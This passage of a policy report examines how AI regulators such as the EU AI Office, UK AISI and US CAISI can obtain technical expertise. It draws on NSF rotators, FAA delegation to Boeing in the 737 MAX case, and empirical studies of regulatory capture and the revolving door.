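Despite all this, the office has attracted some good people. Its safety unit recruited Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. Senior posts took longer to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the job was still vacant the following May. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. It has also appointed Matthieu Delescluse to head the safety unit, a post that had been vacant (MLex, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

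The office may still be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Adding 40 posts to the two enforcement units would bring them to 111 people, not all of whom would work on such models.

### Power in one place, expertise in another

| | UK AISI | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
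|---|---|---|---|
| Power over AI developers | None; relies on voluntary agreements | None; relies on voluntary agreements | Can demand information and access, order corrections and impose fines |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small teams | More than 140 in all, 71 of them in the two enforcement units |
| Who can apply | People of any nationality, though not for every role | US citizens | EU citizens |
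| Leadership in 2026 | Interim director | Two directors gone by July, then an acting one | Safety head and chief scientific adviser in post |

AISI has the strongest technical team of the three but no legal power. The EU AI Office has legal power, with a weaker team. CAISI has little technical staff or legal power, although the US government has the most influence over the American companies that build many of the leading models.

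The AI Office needs expertise even to make good use of its power to demand documents. If it asks a company for safety test results, it may get a long report full of reassuring scores, and someone has to judge how hard the company's testers tried. AISI's staff know what to ask, but a company can decline to answer.

AISI's testers can take their knowledge to a body with regulatory power by moving from London to the European Commission in Brussels, as Grosse-Holz did. But the posts the Commission advertised in 2026 are open only to EU citizens, which rules out most of AISI's British and American staff.

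## Borrowed experts: secondments and delegated staff

An agency can borrow a specialist from an employer who expects her back, rather than hire her permanently. This is called a secondment, and it differs from other ways of getting help in who pays the specialist, who directs her work, where she goes afterwards, and what happens to her knowledge when she leaves. The table lists the usual arrangements.

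| | Who pays | Who directs the work | Where the person goes afterwards | What happens to the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent employee | The agency | The agency | Stays, or finds another job | Remains while she does, but ages |
| Secondee | Her home employer, the agency, or both | The agency | Back to her employer | Leaves with her unless colleagues have learned it |
| Contractor | The agency, through a contract | The contractor, within the contract's terms | To the next client | The agency keeps the report but little of the skill |
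| Outside adviser | Mainly her own employer | Nobody; she answers the agency's questions | She never left her job | The agency keeps the advice |
| Delegated company employee | The regulated company | The company, under the agency's rules | She never left the company | Stays in the company |

Secondees count as in-house expertise while they are on loan, because the agency decides what they work on each day. Delegated employees may do the same checks, but they do not count as in-house expertise.

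### The National Science Foundation's rotators

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has borrowed scientists, whom it calls rotators, for decades. NSF funds research rather than licensing it, so its rotators are not inspectors. Funders still matter for hazardous research because they see a proposal before the experiment begins, when it is easiest to change or refuse. They can also attach safety conditions to a grant. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF asks for about $655 million for AI and $249 million for biotechnology. However, NSF can withhold only its own money, so a company with its own funds can carry on after a refusal.

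Most rotators come under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. According to GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018), the foundation signs an agreement with the scientist's home institution, which continues to employ and pay her, and the foundation reimburses most of the cost. The first assignment lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it to four. Many rotators serve as programme directors, who choose outside reviewers for research proposals and recommend which proposals to fund. Others have run divisions.

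The Act lets universities, state and local governments and certain non-profit bodies lend staff. It does not cover ordinary companies, so a regulator could not use it to borrow an engineer from a commercial AI developer.

Between 2008 and 2017 these rotators made up about 12% of the foundation's workforce and 17% of its staff costs. That works out at roughly $242,000 a year for each rotator and $159,000 for everyone else, but the second figure includes administrative staff, so the gap overstates the extra cost of borrowing a scientist. The foundation's inspector general estimated that using rotators instead of permanent employees cost an extra $6.7 million in fiscal 2012.

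Much of the premium comes from pay. Rotators keep their university salaries, and the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013) explains that the usual federal limits do not apply. In fiscal 2017, 63 of the 162 rotators earned more than the $187,000 ceiling for senior federal executives. Their average salary was about $224,000, and 36 of them worked in the computing or engineering directorates. This exemption may be the Act's most useful feature for an agency that cannot match outside pay for computer scientists.

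The foundation has tried to cut the cost of rotators without deterring them. Under agreements negotiated since fiscal 2017, home institutions must normally contribute at least 10% of salary and benefits. The foundation also stopped compensating new rotators for lost consulting income and limited funded trips home to 12 a year. It kept the living allowance because a task force expected many rotators to leave if it ended.

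Those trips let rotators continue their own research, which keeps their knowledge current but also keeps them close to their employers. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars a rotator from handling an application from the university that employs her. She may do outside consulting in her own time if the foundation's lawyers clear it. A 2017 law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Personnel oversight*, also required the foundation to improve how it records and manages rotators' known conflicts, and to justify to Congress each year any salary above the executive ceiling.

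### Who may supervise whom

Auditors later objected to how much authority the foundation gave people it did not employ. In 2022 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment policy, said that borrowed staff could lead projects but could not rate, reward or discipline federal employees. It warned that letting them do so would create a significant conflict of interest.

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found that rotators still held 27 of the foundation's 279 supervisory posts in October 2024. The 27 included six of the eight assistant directors, who ran the scientific directorates. As a result, 827 people, or 41% of the workforce, reported indirectly to rotators. The foundation advertised two more supervisory jobs to rotators even after the personnel office confirmed in September 2024 that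 using them as supervisors broke its rules.

The foundation has since moved away from relying on rotators. *NSF initiates more layoffs amid major agency shake-up* (Harvey, 2025) describes an internal memo that planned to cut temporary staff from 368 to 70. According to *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (Zhang, 2026), rotators no longer supervise federal employees, and all seven directorate heads in post in May 2026 were career staff. The inspector general had asked the foundation only to stop rotators from supervising. The planned cut of about 80% was part of a wider restructuring, so it is not evidence that rotators had done poor scientific work.

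There is little evidence either way. GAO found in 2018 that the National Science Foundation had never fully evaluated what rotators contributed, which officials said was difficult because rotators worked alongside permanent staff. The foundation's *IPA Rotator Study* (2022) suggests that rotators made the workforce more diverse and strengthened ties with institutions around the country. A regulator would also want to know whether rotators made better technical judgements than permanent staff.

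### Secondments in Brussels and London

The European Commission borrows staff as seconded national experts. Their employers normally keep paying their salaries, while the Commission pays a living allowance and directs their work. Secondments usually last no more than four years in total. Most of these experts come from national governments and other public bodies, so they tend to know how their own country supervises an industry. That knowledge could help the EU AI Office with investigations, but would do less to address the office's shortage of people who can build difficult tests of AI models.

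The AI Security Institute (AISI) also allows for secondments. According to a job advertisement for its Red Team, which attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, benefits may differ for people who join this way. The institute doesn't say in the advertisement which employers lend staff. This matters because a secondee from a university would raise much the same concerns as an NSF rotator, while one from an AI company might be testing her own employer's product.

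### Does borrowing keep an agency up to date?

The argument for secondment is that it keeps the agency up to date, because practitioners know their field's current methods and short loans mean that newer practitioners keep replacing them.

Borrowed experts mostly do bring technical expertise, but only in the work they do themselves. A virologist on loan knows her own laboratory's methods and perhaps those of a few others. She may know nothing about the law, how to write a finding that survives a challenge, or how to question someone who is reluctant to answer. The uneven inspections in the Select Agent Program suggest that scientific training does not teach these skills.

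Learning them uses up part of a short loan, which weakens the second premise. A permanent NSF employee told GAO that one rotator, who took an executive post without an experienced federal deputy, had a steep learning curve that caused inefficiencies throughout the first year. This is one anecdote, but NRC resident inspectors also said they needed at least a year to learn a plant. The table assumes that learning takes a year, that all of an agency's staff serve terms of the same length, and that their starting dates are evenly spread.

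| Length of service | Average time since leaving the field | Share of service left after the learning year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 50% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 75% |
| 20 years | 10 years | 95% |

A two-year secondee has the most current knowledge of the field but spends half the secondment learning the job. A four-year secondment looks better because it halves that share and adds only a year to the average time away from the field. This calculation is crude, because newcomers do useful work while they learn and permanent inspectors can keep studying. It also ignores recruitment. An agency with 40 seconded posts would have to find 20 people a year if each stayed two years, and employers may not want to release their best staff.

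Even if both premises held, the conclusion would not follow, because an agency whose staff have current knowledge can still lose what it learned five years ago. The NRC never checked whether Davis-Besse had searched for its leak as planned, and an agency whose staff change every two years would be more likely to lose track of a promise like that. According to the foundation's own staffing plan, constant turnover made smooth handovers difficult.

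Pairing borrowed staff with permanent ones helps. In November 2017, six of the foundation's seven scientific directorates had a rotator in charge and a federal employee as deputy. Executives told GAO that the rotator brought ties to the research community and the deputy knew the institution's history. But the foundation did not require pairing, and in two divisions rotators held both top posts.

An agency can also lend its own staff. *National Science Foundation: External Assignments* reports that the foundation sent 45 employees to outside organisations between 1995 and 2000, 29 of them to universities. A permanent inspector who spent a year in a laboratory would come back with newer knowledge and still remember past cases, but someone would have to cover her inspections.

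Loyalty is harder to manage. A recruit can sell her shares in a former employer, but a secondee's interest in her employer lasts as long as the secondment. Even if the agency keeps her off cases involving her employer, she may have to help write a rule that would cost the employer money. For an agency that oversees AI, university scientists are usually a safer choice than company engineers, though some of them depend on AI companies for grants or computing power.

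### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to check on its behalf that parts of a design meet its safety rules. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual company engineers, who dealt directly with the agency. Since 2009, Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets the company select and manage a unit of its own staff to do this work under FAA oversight.

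There are good practical reasons for delegating. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

By then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single failure could set it off.

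The FAA delegated more of the certification to Boeing as the project went on. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, it initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had first presented MCAS as a minor addition to an existing system, but later let it act at low speeds and move the horizontal tail about four times as far. Key FAA staff did not know how powerful it had become.

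The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, while Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500.

Boeing's unit had technical expertise. The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the delegated staff who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. Engineers in that position have to tell the government about problems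 that could delay their own employer's most important product.

A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary, however, judged in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and advised the FAA to keep delegating. The FAA's own decisions were also at fault. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while it waited for Boeing to change the software. FAA staff could evidently assess the danger once they knew what MCAS did, but the agency still had to act on their assessment.

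### The staff an agency has to keep

An agency can borrow a large share of its technical labour if its own employees can tell when the borrowed work is wrong. The FAA needed people who followed the whole design closely enough to notice that a minor feature had become a major one, because that shift should have changed what the agency delegated. A few specialists reading finished reports could not have noticed this, since each report might look sound on its own.

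The agency also needs people with contributory expertise who can repeat a sample of the checks, which the company should not be able to predict. An AI regulator that accepted developers' own test results would need to rerun some of the tests. If it used secondees for this, it would need a permanent employee to keep the records and ensure that no secondee tested her own employer's model.

Permanent staff should make the final decisions too. The federal rule on supervision supports this, because a borrowed manager who decides her colleagues' ratings and bonuses can influence their findings without writing any herself.

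### What has changed at the FAA

Congress tightened the rules on delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve new members of the delegated units at makers of large aircraft and assign its own safety advisers to those units. Company supervisors who interfere with a unit member's work face civil penalties. The Act also restricts delegating the certification of new safety-critical features until the FAA has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions, including those about how quickly pilots will react.

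The changes have not fully separated the delegated engineers from company pressure. An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the engineers' unit had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation.

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorization for another three years, and that September it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks with the agency. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching the aircraft being built.

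## Regulatory capture and the revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of staff, in either direction, between a regulator and the field it regulates. Unlike Boeing's delegated engineers, who were paid by the company whose aircraft they checked, a government inspector is not paid by the company she inspects, but she may have recently worked for such a company or hope to join one soon. Critics say the revolving door leads to regulatory capture, meaning decisions that favour the regulated field over the public.

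The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of capture in 1971, but the debate over the revolving door long relied mainly on anecdotes. Researchers have since followed the careers of tens of thousands of regulators. Some found that officials were lenient with the firms that later hired them, while others found stricter enforcement where people moved between regulators and industry. Both findings can be true, because "capture" covers several kinds of behaviour, and a study that detects one may miss the others.

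### Four mechanisms

In a quid pro quo, a regulator goes easy on a company in the hope of a job there. Occasionally there is clear evidence of a crime. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, pleaded guilty to a corruption felony for inflating the price of a lease of Boeing 767s to $23.5 billion before she joined Boeing. She spent nine months in jail, according to Emery and Faccio's *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*.

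Companies can usually influence inspectors through hiring without making an explicit deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that everyone can see whom a company hires, whereas a bribe has to stay secret. When a lenient inspector gets a good job, other inspectors see that leniency is rewarded, and the company can always say that it hired her for her skill. If this is happening, we would expect inspectors to become more lenient shortly before they leave, mainly towards companies likely to hire them, and the effect to weaken when those companies stop hiring. The temptation is probably greatest for people who know they will have to move on, such as AISI staff on a "tour of duty" or specialists at the EU AI Office, whose contracts end after six years at most.

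An inspector may also favour the company she came from, because she has friends there, is proud of her old work or still owns shares. Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door between U.S. Regulatory Agencies*, calls a former employer's influence on a regulator's thinking "cognitive capture". This favouritism is likely to begin when the inspector arrives and to benefit one company, perhaps at its rivals' expense. Agencies that hire from the field run this risk, and it is greater for agencies that borrow staff, because a secondee is still employed by the organisation that lent her.

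In cultural capture, a term associated with the law professor James Kwak, regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, look up to them or spend their days among them. This can happen without any bargain, and to regulators who never worked in the industry. The result should be sincere leniency towards the whole field, including from inspectors who will never leave the agency. Resident inspectors and scientists who trained in the field they now inspect are both exposed to it. Cultural capture can take more than one form. In their study of Australian nursing-home inspectors, Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite distinguished between identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes that struggled to meet the standards, and lacking toughness.

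Finally, even an unbiased inspector can reach the conclusion a company wants if all her information comes from that company. The FAA was in this position with the 737 MAX, regardless of its staff's career plans. This dependence should produce mistakes wherever the company is the only source, no matter who the inspector is, and agencies with the least in-house expertise are the most exposed. Hiring from the field reduces the dependence but increases the risk that staff will favour former employers, so a ban on industry recruits could leave an agency more captured than before.

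### Why job prospects might make regulators stricter

The prospect of an outside job could also improve a regulator's work. Yeon-Koo Che (1995) and Heski Bar-Isaac and Joel Shapiro (2011) developed versions of this idea, which Duchin and Wang call the competence view in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (2024). Employers cannot easily tell how good a regulator is, but they can see that she found a well-hidden fault or won a difficult case. She therefore has a reason to learn the job thoroughly and do it visibly well. The agency also benefits, because able people will accept a government salary for a few years if it leads to a better job.

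In Che's model, the prospect of a job in industry encourages a regulator to acquire expertise, but then gives her a reason to favour the firm that might employ her. She could be lenient with that firm even if she is strict with nearly all the others.

The regulatory schooling hypothesis holds that firms hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules and the agency's concerns, not to reward them for leniency. If so, the firm should become safer or more compliant after the hire. This would benefit the public, but it would be weak evidence of how the regulator behaved while in office.

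In *The revolving door*, Zheng proposes a market-expansion theory of strictness, in which regulators try to increase demand for the services they will sell after they leave. More investigations and heavier penalties create work for lawyers and consultants. So do complicated rules and flexible standards, because a laboratory that can easily understand its obligations doesn't need to hire a former inspector to explain them.

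The signalling and market expansion theories both predict more enforcement, so a rise in fines is consistent with either. Only market expansion, however, gives regulators a reason to make rules needlessly complex. Such complexity would be a particular danger in research, where rules already leave much to judgement and scientists can lose weeks to paperwork that makes nobody safer. Zheng presents market expansion as a neglected possibility and does not claim that it describes most regulators.

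### Evidence of leniency

The strongest evidence of a quid pro quo comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide how much protection an inventor's idea deserves. Law firms file most applications, and many hire former examiners. In *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann compared examiners' decisions on firms that later hired them with their decisions on other firms, using data on more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications from 2001 to 2015. About 1,000 of the examiners left to practise patent law, and they granted 10% to 16% more patents to their future employers, according to a review of the research by Chicago Booth, Wollmann's business school.

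The effect remained after Tabakovic and Wollmann accounted for these examiners' generosity to all applicants and the quality of the firms' applications. It disappeared during the dot-com bust and the Great Recession, when firms were hiring less, and returned when hiring recovered. This pattern suggests that the prospect of a job influenced examiners' decisions.

Another test used the location of each examiner's old university, which helps predict where the examiner will later want to work. Examiners who later left the office had been more generous to firms near their old universities. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern, which suggests that fondness for the area doesn't explain it. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received about 25% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners held those applications to a lower standard. Citations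 are a rough measure of quality, but all of these results are consistent with examiners favoring prospective employers. Wollmann thinks examiners learn to keep their future careers in mind, without discussing any exchange with firms.

In *Caught in the Revolving Door*, Katic (2024) studied a case closer to research hazards, the US Department of Agriculture's approval of genetically engineered crops. Companies got faster approvals before a regulator left to become their in-house lobbyist, mainly just before the move, but not afterward. If the companies had been hiring for knowledge or contacts, the benefit should have come after the regulator joined them.

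Better applications are an unlikely explanation for the quick approvals. In earlier work on approvals between 1995 and 2010, Katic found that companies with worse regulatory records were more likely to form such ties. The timing suggests that regulators helped their future employers while still in office. It doesn't show that they approved dangerous crops, because a quick decision can be correct, and a company might have got a faster decision by answering questions promptly.

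Studies of drug reviewers show how often they move to industry, but much less about how they behave before they leave. Bien and Prasad reported in 2016 that, of 55 medical reviewers who had assessed cancer drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration between 2001 and 2010, 15 (27%) later worked or consulted for the biopharmaceutical industry. That is common enough that most reviewers probably know someone who has done it. The count doesn't show whether those 15 had been more lenient than the other 40, which would require comparing their decisions on similar drugs.

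### Evidence of strictness and skill

Research on banking regulators has found little sign that they widely trade leniency for jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2013), in *The Revolving Door in Banking Regulation*, used profiles from a professional networking site to track the job moves of 34,064 current and former regulators, and compared these moves with how often regulators in each state took formal action against banks. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was heavy. If they were trading leniency for jobs, more should have left when it was light.

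This counts against the idea that banks routinely reward leniency, but the comparison covers whole states, not individuals, so it cannot show whether the people who left had been strict. A few examiners could have gone easy on particular banks without affecting the state's totals. The profiles also came from people who chose to post their careers online, which older and retired regulators were less likely to do. Lucca and colleagues conclude only that the revolving door is not blatantly distorting regulation, and they leave open what happens in a few critical positions.

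The same data show that agencies had trouble keeping their best-educated staff, who left for the private sector sooner than others. Agencies lose expertise when these people leave, even if all of them were honest.

Evidence from companies gives some support to the regulatory schooling hypothesis. Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average. Firms also reduced their debt relative to their assets, partly by paying smaller dividends. Hiring an executive with no regulatory background, or a former regulator from an agency that did not oversee the firm, had no such effect.

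Share prices rose by 0.6% more than the industry's on the day a hire was announced, which suggests that investors approved. They might have expected either better management or favours from the agency, so the rise alone doesn't favour the schooling explanation. The drop in risk is evidence for schooling, although a firm that had already decided to become safer might hire a former regulator as part of the plan. Shive and Forster found little evidence that fines or other enforcement fell in the two years before or after a hire. However, they could see only public enforcement, and a regulator may help a firm by not opening a case.

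The largest effects come from *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), which examined the heads of 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. It classed agency heads as revolving-door regulators if they had spent more than six consecutive months in the private sector both before and after the job. According to the 2024 draft, agencies led by such people took 53% more enforcement actions a year, and their total penalties were 486% higher, or nearly six times as large. These agencies were also 45% to 60% more likely to issue rules of above-average complexity, measured by length, the use of words such as "must", and the number of logical conditions.

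Stricter enforcement fits the competence view, while Zheng's theory predicts the added complexity, and both could be at work. Duchin and colleagues compared each agency with itself over time, so the result can't be explained just by naturally strict agencies attracting people from industry. But a president who already wants a crackdown might choose an experienced corporate lawyer to head the agency, in which case the desire for a crackdown would explain both the appointment and the stricter enforcement. A few very large penalties could also inflate the dollar figure. The sample size is unclear because the draft gives it as roughly 500 regulators in one place and 1,338 in another.

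### Why the studies disagree

One reason studies of the revolving door can disagree is that a person can be strict in general but lenient towards a future employer. Elisabeth Kempf followed 245 credit analysts at the ratings agency Moody's and found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate ones, as the competence view predicts. But analysts who had been lenient towards a particular bank were also more likely to get a job there. Averaging all of such an analyst's ratings would have suggested competence, while examining only those involving her future employer would have suggested capture.

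An agency could impose a record total of fines in a year while one of its staff did a favour for one company, so studies that add up annual fines cannot rule out the kind of favouritism Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent examiners. Their study, however, doesn't show whether the examiners who left were better than their colleagues at the rest of their work.

An official's discretion over individual companies also matters. A patent examiner or crop regulator makes a decision about one applicant, who will know which official to credit for a favourable result. The head of an agency sets policy for thousands of companies, most of which will never offer her a job. Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fall between the two. Ed deHaan and his colleagues found that SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had won tougher settlements than their peers, which seems to support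 the view that firms hire regulators for their competence. However, deHaan concedes that these lawyers might have picked the easiest cases or declined to pursue certain companies. Among SEC lawyers in Washington, the result was the opposite, at least for criminal investigations.

Most of this evidence concerns people who leave an agency, but an agency that hires from the field also has to worry about the people it brings in. Barbosa and Straub studied officials who bought supplies for public health services in Brazil. Officials who later joined private suppliers had paid lower prices than their colleagues, while those who had come from a supplier bought more from suppliers they had ties to, and at higher prices. If this holds elsewhere, hiring from industry is riskier than letting staff leave for it.

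Two studies of the US Federal Communications Commission reached different conclusions about commissioners with a background in broadcasting. Gormley linked such appointments in 1979 to decisions that favoured the industry, but Cohen found in 1986 that a commissioner's background made little difference to voting. Cohen also found that commissioners who went on to work in the industry voted in its favour more often during their last year. These findings may not hold for other regulators.

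There is probably no single revolving-door rule that suits every agency. Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo looked at 6,430 directors and executives of large American companies and found that 495 had worked in government. They argue in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post that the rules should differ by agency and by the job a person moves to, because the risks differ too.

Of the settings above, crop approval most resembles the oversight of hazardous research. In both, a specialist judges something new, largely from information the applicant supplied, and few other people could check the decision. Patent examination and drug review share these features, but bank supervision and the leadership of federal agencies are less similar. The findings of leniency therefore deserve more weight here than the much larger enforcement figures for agency heads.

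Inspectors of pathogen laboratories and of AI companies also probably face different temptations. An inspector in the Select Agent Program oversees hundreds of laboratories, including government and university ones, and few of them could offer her a much higher salary. The bigger danger is probably that she comes to share their outlook. An AI tester may have only a handful of likely employers, each able to pay several times what the government does, and she meets them all through her work. These conditions are close to the ones that De Chiara and Schwarz think make leniency worthwhile, namely frequent contact and a company that expects to deal with the agency for years. No career study has yet examined either group.

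### What each remedy can reach

Governments have several ways to limit these risks, and none of them deals with every mechanism.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves alone | Effect on recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period before joining a regulated company | Leniency in hope of a job | Loyalty to a former employer; shared outlook | Deters people who plan to return to industry |
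| Recusal from cases involving a former employer | Favour to that employer | Hopes of a job elsewhere; shared outlook | Small for the recruit, but the agency loses her knowledge of that company |
| Sale of shares | Financial interest in a company's success | Friendship; hopes of a job | Expensive for people from fast-growing companies |
| Rotation between sites or companies | Attachment to one site's staff | An outlook common to the whole field | Deters people if they have to move house |
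| Second reviewer | One person's leniency, whatever its cause | Blind spots and company information that both reviewers share | Little for the recruit, but the agency needs more experts |

Post-employment restrictions either bar former officials from certain jobs, usually for a year or two, or let them take the job but bar them from dealing with their old agency. The United States uses both. Some federal employees face one-year bans on specific jobs, and a lifetime ban on "switching sides" prohibits former employees from representing a private party in a matter where they previously represented the government. According to Chicago Booth, these rules apply in narrow circumstances and leave most federal employees free to join the private sector.

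The crop study suggests that bans on contact come too late, because companies benefit before the regulator leaves. A ban on taking the industry job makes leniency less rewarding, and there is some evidence that such limits work. Duchin and Wang cite a study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues in which SEC lawyers brought more enforcement actions after they became subject to stricter limits. Emery and Faccio describe similar results for state insurance commissioners, who supervised insurers more strictly where the law restricted their move to the industry. More enforcement isn't always better enforcement, but both results are what one would expect if the prospect of industry jobs had been encouraging leniency.

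The right length for a ban is less clear. Emery and Faccio tracked 420,153 people in senior corporate posts and found that a firm's chance of winning a government contract rose by 74% to 87% when it appointed a former official who had left the agency within the previous two years. There was no increase if the official had left earlier. This gives some support to a two-year limit, at least for contracts, but it also implies that much of what the official knew had lost its value by then. A ban long enough to prevent favours may therefore also prevent the useful transfer of knowledge that regulatory schooling describes.

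The knowledge that former officials bring to firms can cost the public money. After appointing them, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and they obtained price increases that were 24% larger.

Every ban makes the agency less attractive to join. Kempf warns that cooling-off periods could hurt financial regulators' employment prospects, and Tabakovic and Wollmann add that people who cannot be hired away have less reason to show what they can do. These drawbacks would be especially serious in AI, because a specialist who waits two years to return to a leading company might find that its methods had changed completely. If the EU AI Office barred its contract staff from the industry for a year after their six years ended, they would have to spend that year outside the only field they know well. An agency could pay people through the waiting period, which at AISI's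 top rate would cost £145,000 per person before pension contributions.

De Chiara and Schwarz propose a cheaper rule, which bars inspectors from industry jobs only if they reported nothing wrong. In their model, a project brings a benefit G but has a probability q of being unsafe and causing damage D. They assume that D > G > qD, so the government should approve the project unless someone finds evidence of danger. An inspector can hide evidence she finds, but she cannot invent it.

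Suppose each project has a benefit of 10, a dangerous project causes damage of 50, and one project in ten is dangerous. With an honest inspector, the government approves only the nine safe projects in every ten, for an average gain of 9 per proposed project. With a captured inspector, it approves all ten and gains only 5 on average, because the expected damage is 5 per project. The government could pay the inspector a bonus for reporting danger, but a company that expects many more projects can promise her a very valuable job for staying quiet. A conditional ban makes that promise worthless because it lets her take the job only if she reported danger.

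Nine times out of ten there is no danger to report, so the proposal would bar most honest inspectors from industry jobs. De Chiara and Schwarz also recognise that a company able to influence the safety of its own work might spend less on safety, so that inspectors would find faults and it could hire them. Laboratories and AI developers have that influence. Inspectors who want a job might also exaggerate, for example by describing a missing signature as a serious breach. The rule would work best for findings that another person could easily verify.

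Recusal burdens the recruit less than a ban does, and it addresses the problem seen in Brazil. A 2015 bill in the US Congress would have required financial regulators to recuse themselves for two years from actions that directly or substantially benefited a former employer or client. It would also have banned companies from paying bonuses to employees who left to work for the government. This is a sensible precaution, because a recruit who receives one may still feel indebted to the company. But recusal works better in a large industry than in one with as few leading companies as AI.

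Selling shares is more straightforward, though a recruit may have to give up a fortune, as AISI's chair found. None of the career studies above tests whether divesting makes people more objective. There is no such evidence for rotation either, even at the NRC.

A second reviewer could catch leniency whatever its cause, provided she forms her view before seeing the first reviewer's. Tabakovic and Wollmann doubt that agencies can hide a regulator's identity from a company, because the regulator and the company have to talk so often. But an agency can hide the first reviewer's conclusions from the second, and it can keep the company from knowing which cases will get a second review. It would help if the two reviewers had different backgrounds. Two former employees of the same company might agree for the wrong reasons, and two virologists might both overlook something that an engineer would notice.

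To stop depending on a company's information, an agency needs the power to obtain its own evidence and people who can interpret it. Rules about careers cannot fix this dependence, and strict ones can make it worse if they drive those people away. This is the main reason to start with the remedies that burden recruits least. An agency short of experts could require recruits to sell shares and avoid their former employer's cases, and have a colleague repeat a sample of their work, before it considered a long ban on future jobs.

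### AI companies' hiring of officials in 2026

In 2026, AI companies recruited former officials to work on policy, security and oversight. Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, said in June that he was joining OpenAI, where he would lead a new team on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* reported that Anthropic gave a board seat to a policy official from Trump's first term after a public quarrel with the White House over regulation. In November, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) described how AI companies were recruiting from the intelligence services to protect themselves from foreign spies.

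The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, has been following similar moves by Democrats. In August it began publishing a list, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026). In a companion piece, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) argues that such hiring helps the industry get lax regulation and lucrative contracts.

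That may be so, but a list of names cannot show it. The patent study was convincing because it compared how examiners treated their future employers with how they treated other applicants. Ball worked on policy, so he left no inspection decisions to compare, and Axios describes him as a frequent critic of both the industry and the government. Former spies hired to guard against espionage may never have regulated anyone. These moves show that AI companies value people who understand government and that the government has lost some of those people, but not that anyone was lenient in office.

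The most relevant case for technical regulators is Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who led AI safety at the American institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, a report by the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3. He is to keep advising the US government but will stay out of model evaluations and matters involving OpenAI.

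In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. This criticism makes it less likely that OpenAI chose him as a reward for leniency. But a statement made on joining a board is weak evidence about a person's earlier or later decisions, and Christiano himself asked outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify.

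His recusal shows the drawback of this remedy in a small field. The government keeps his advice but loses his help with testing models, which few other people can do as well. Recusal also doesn't remove every conflict, since general advice on AI policy can still affect OpenAI.

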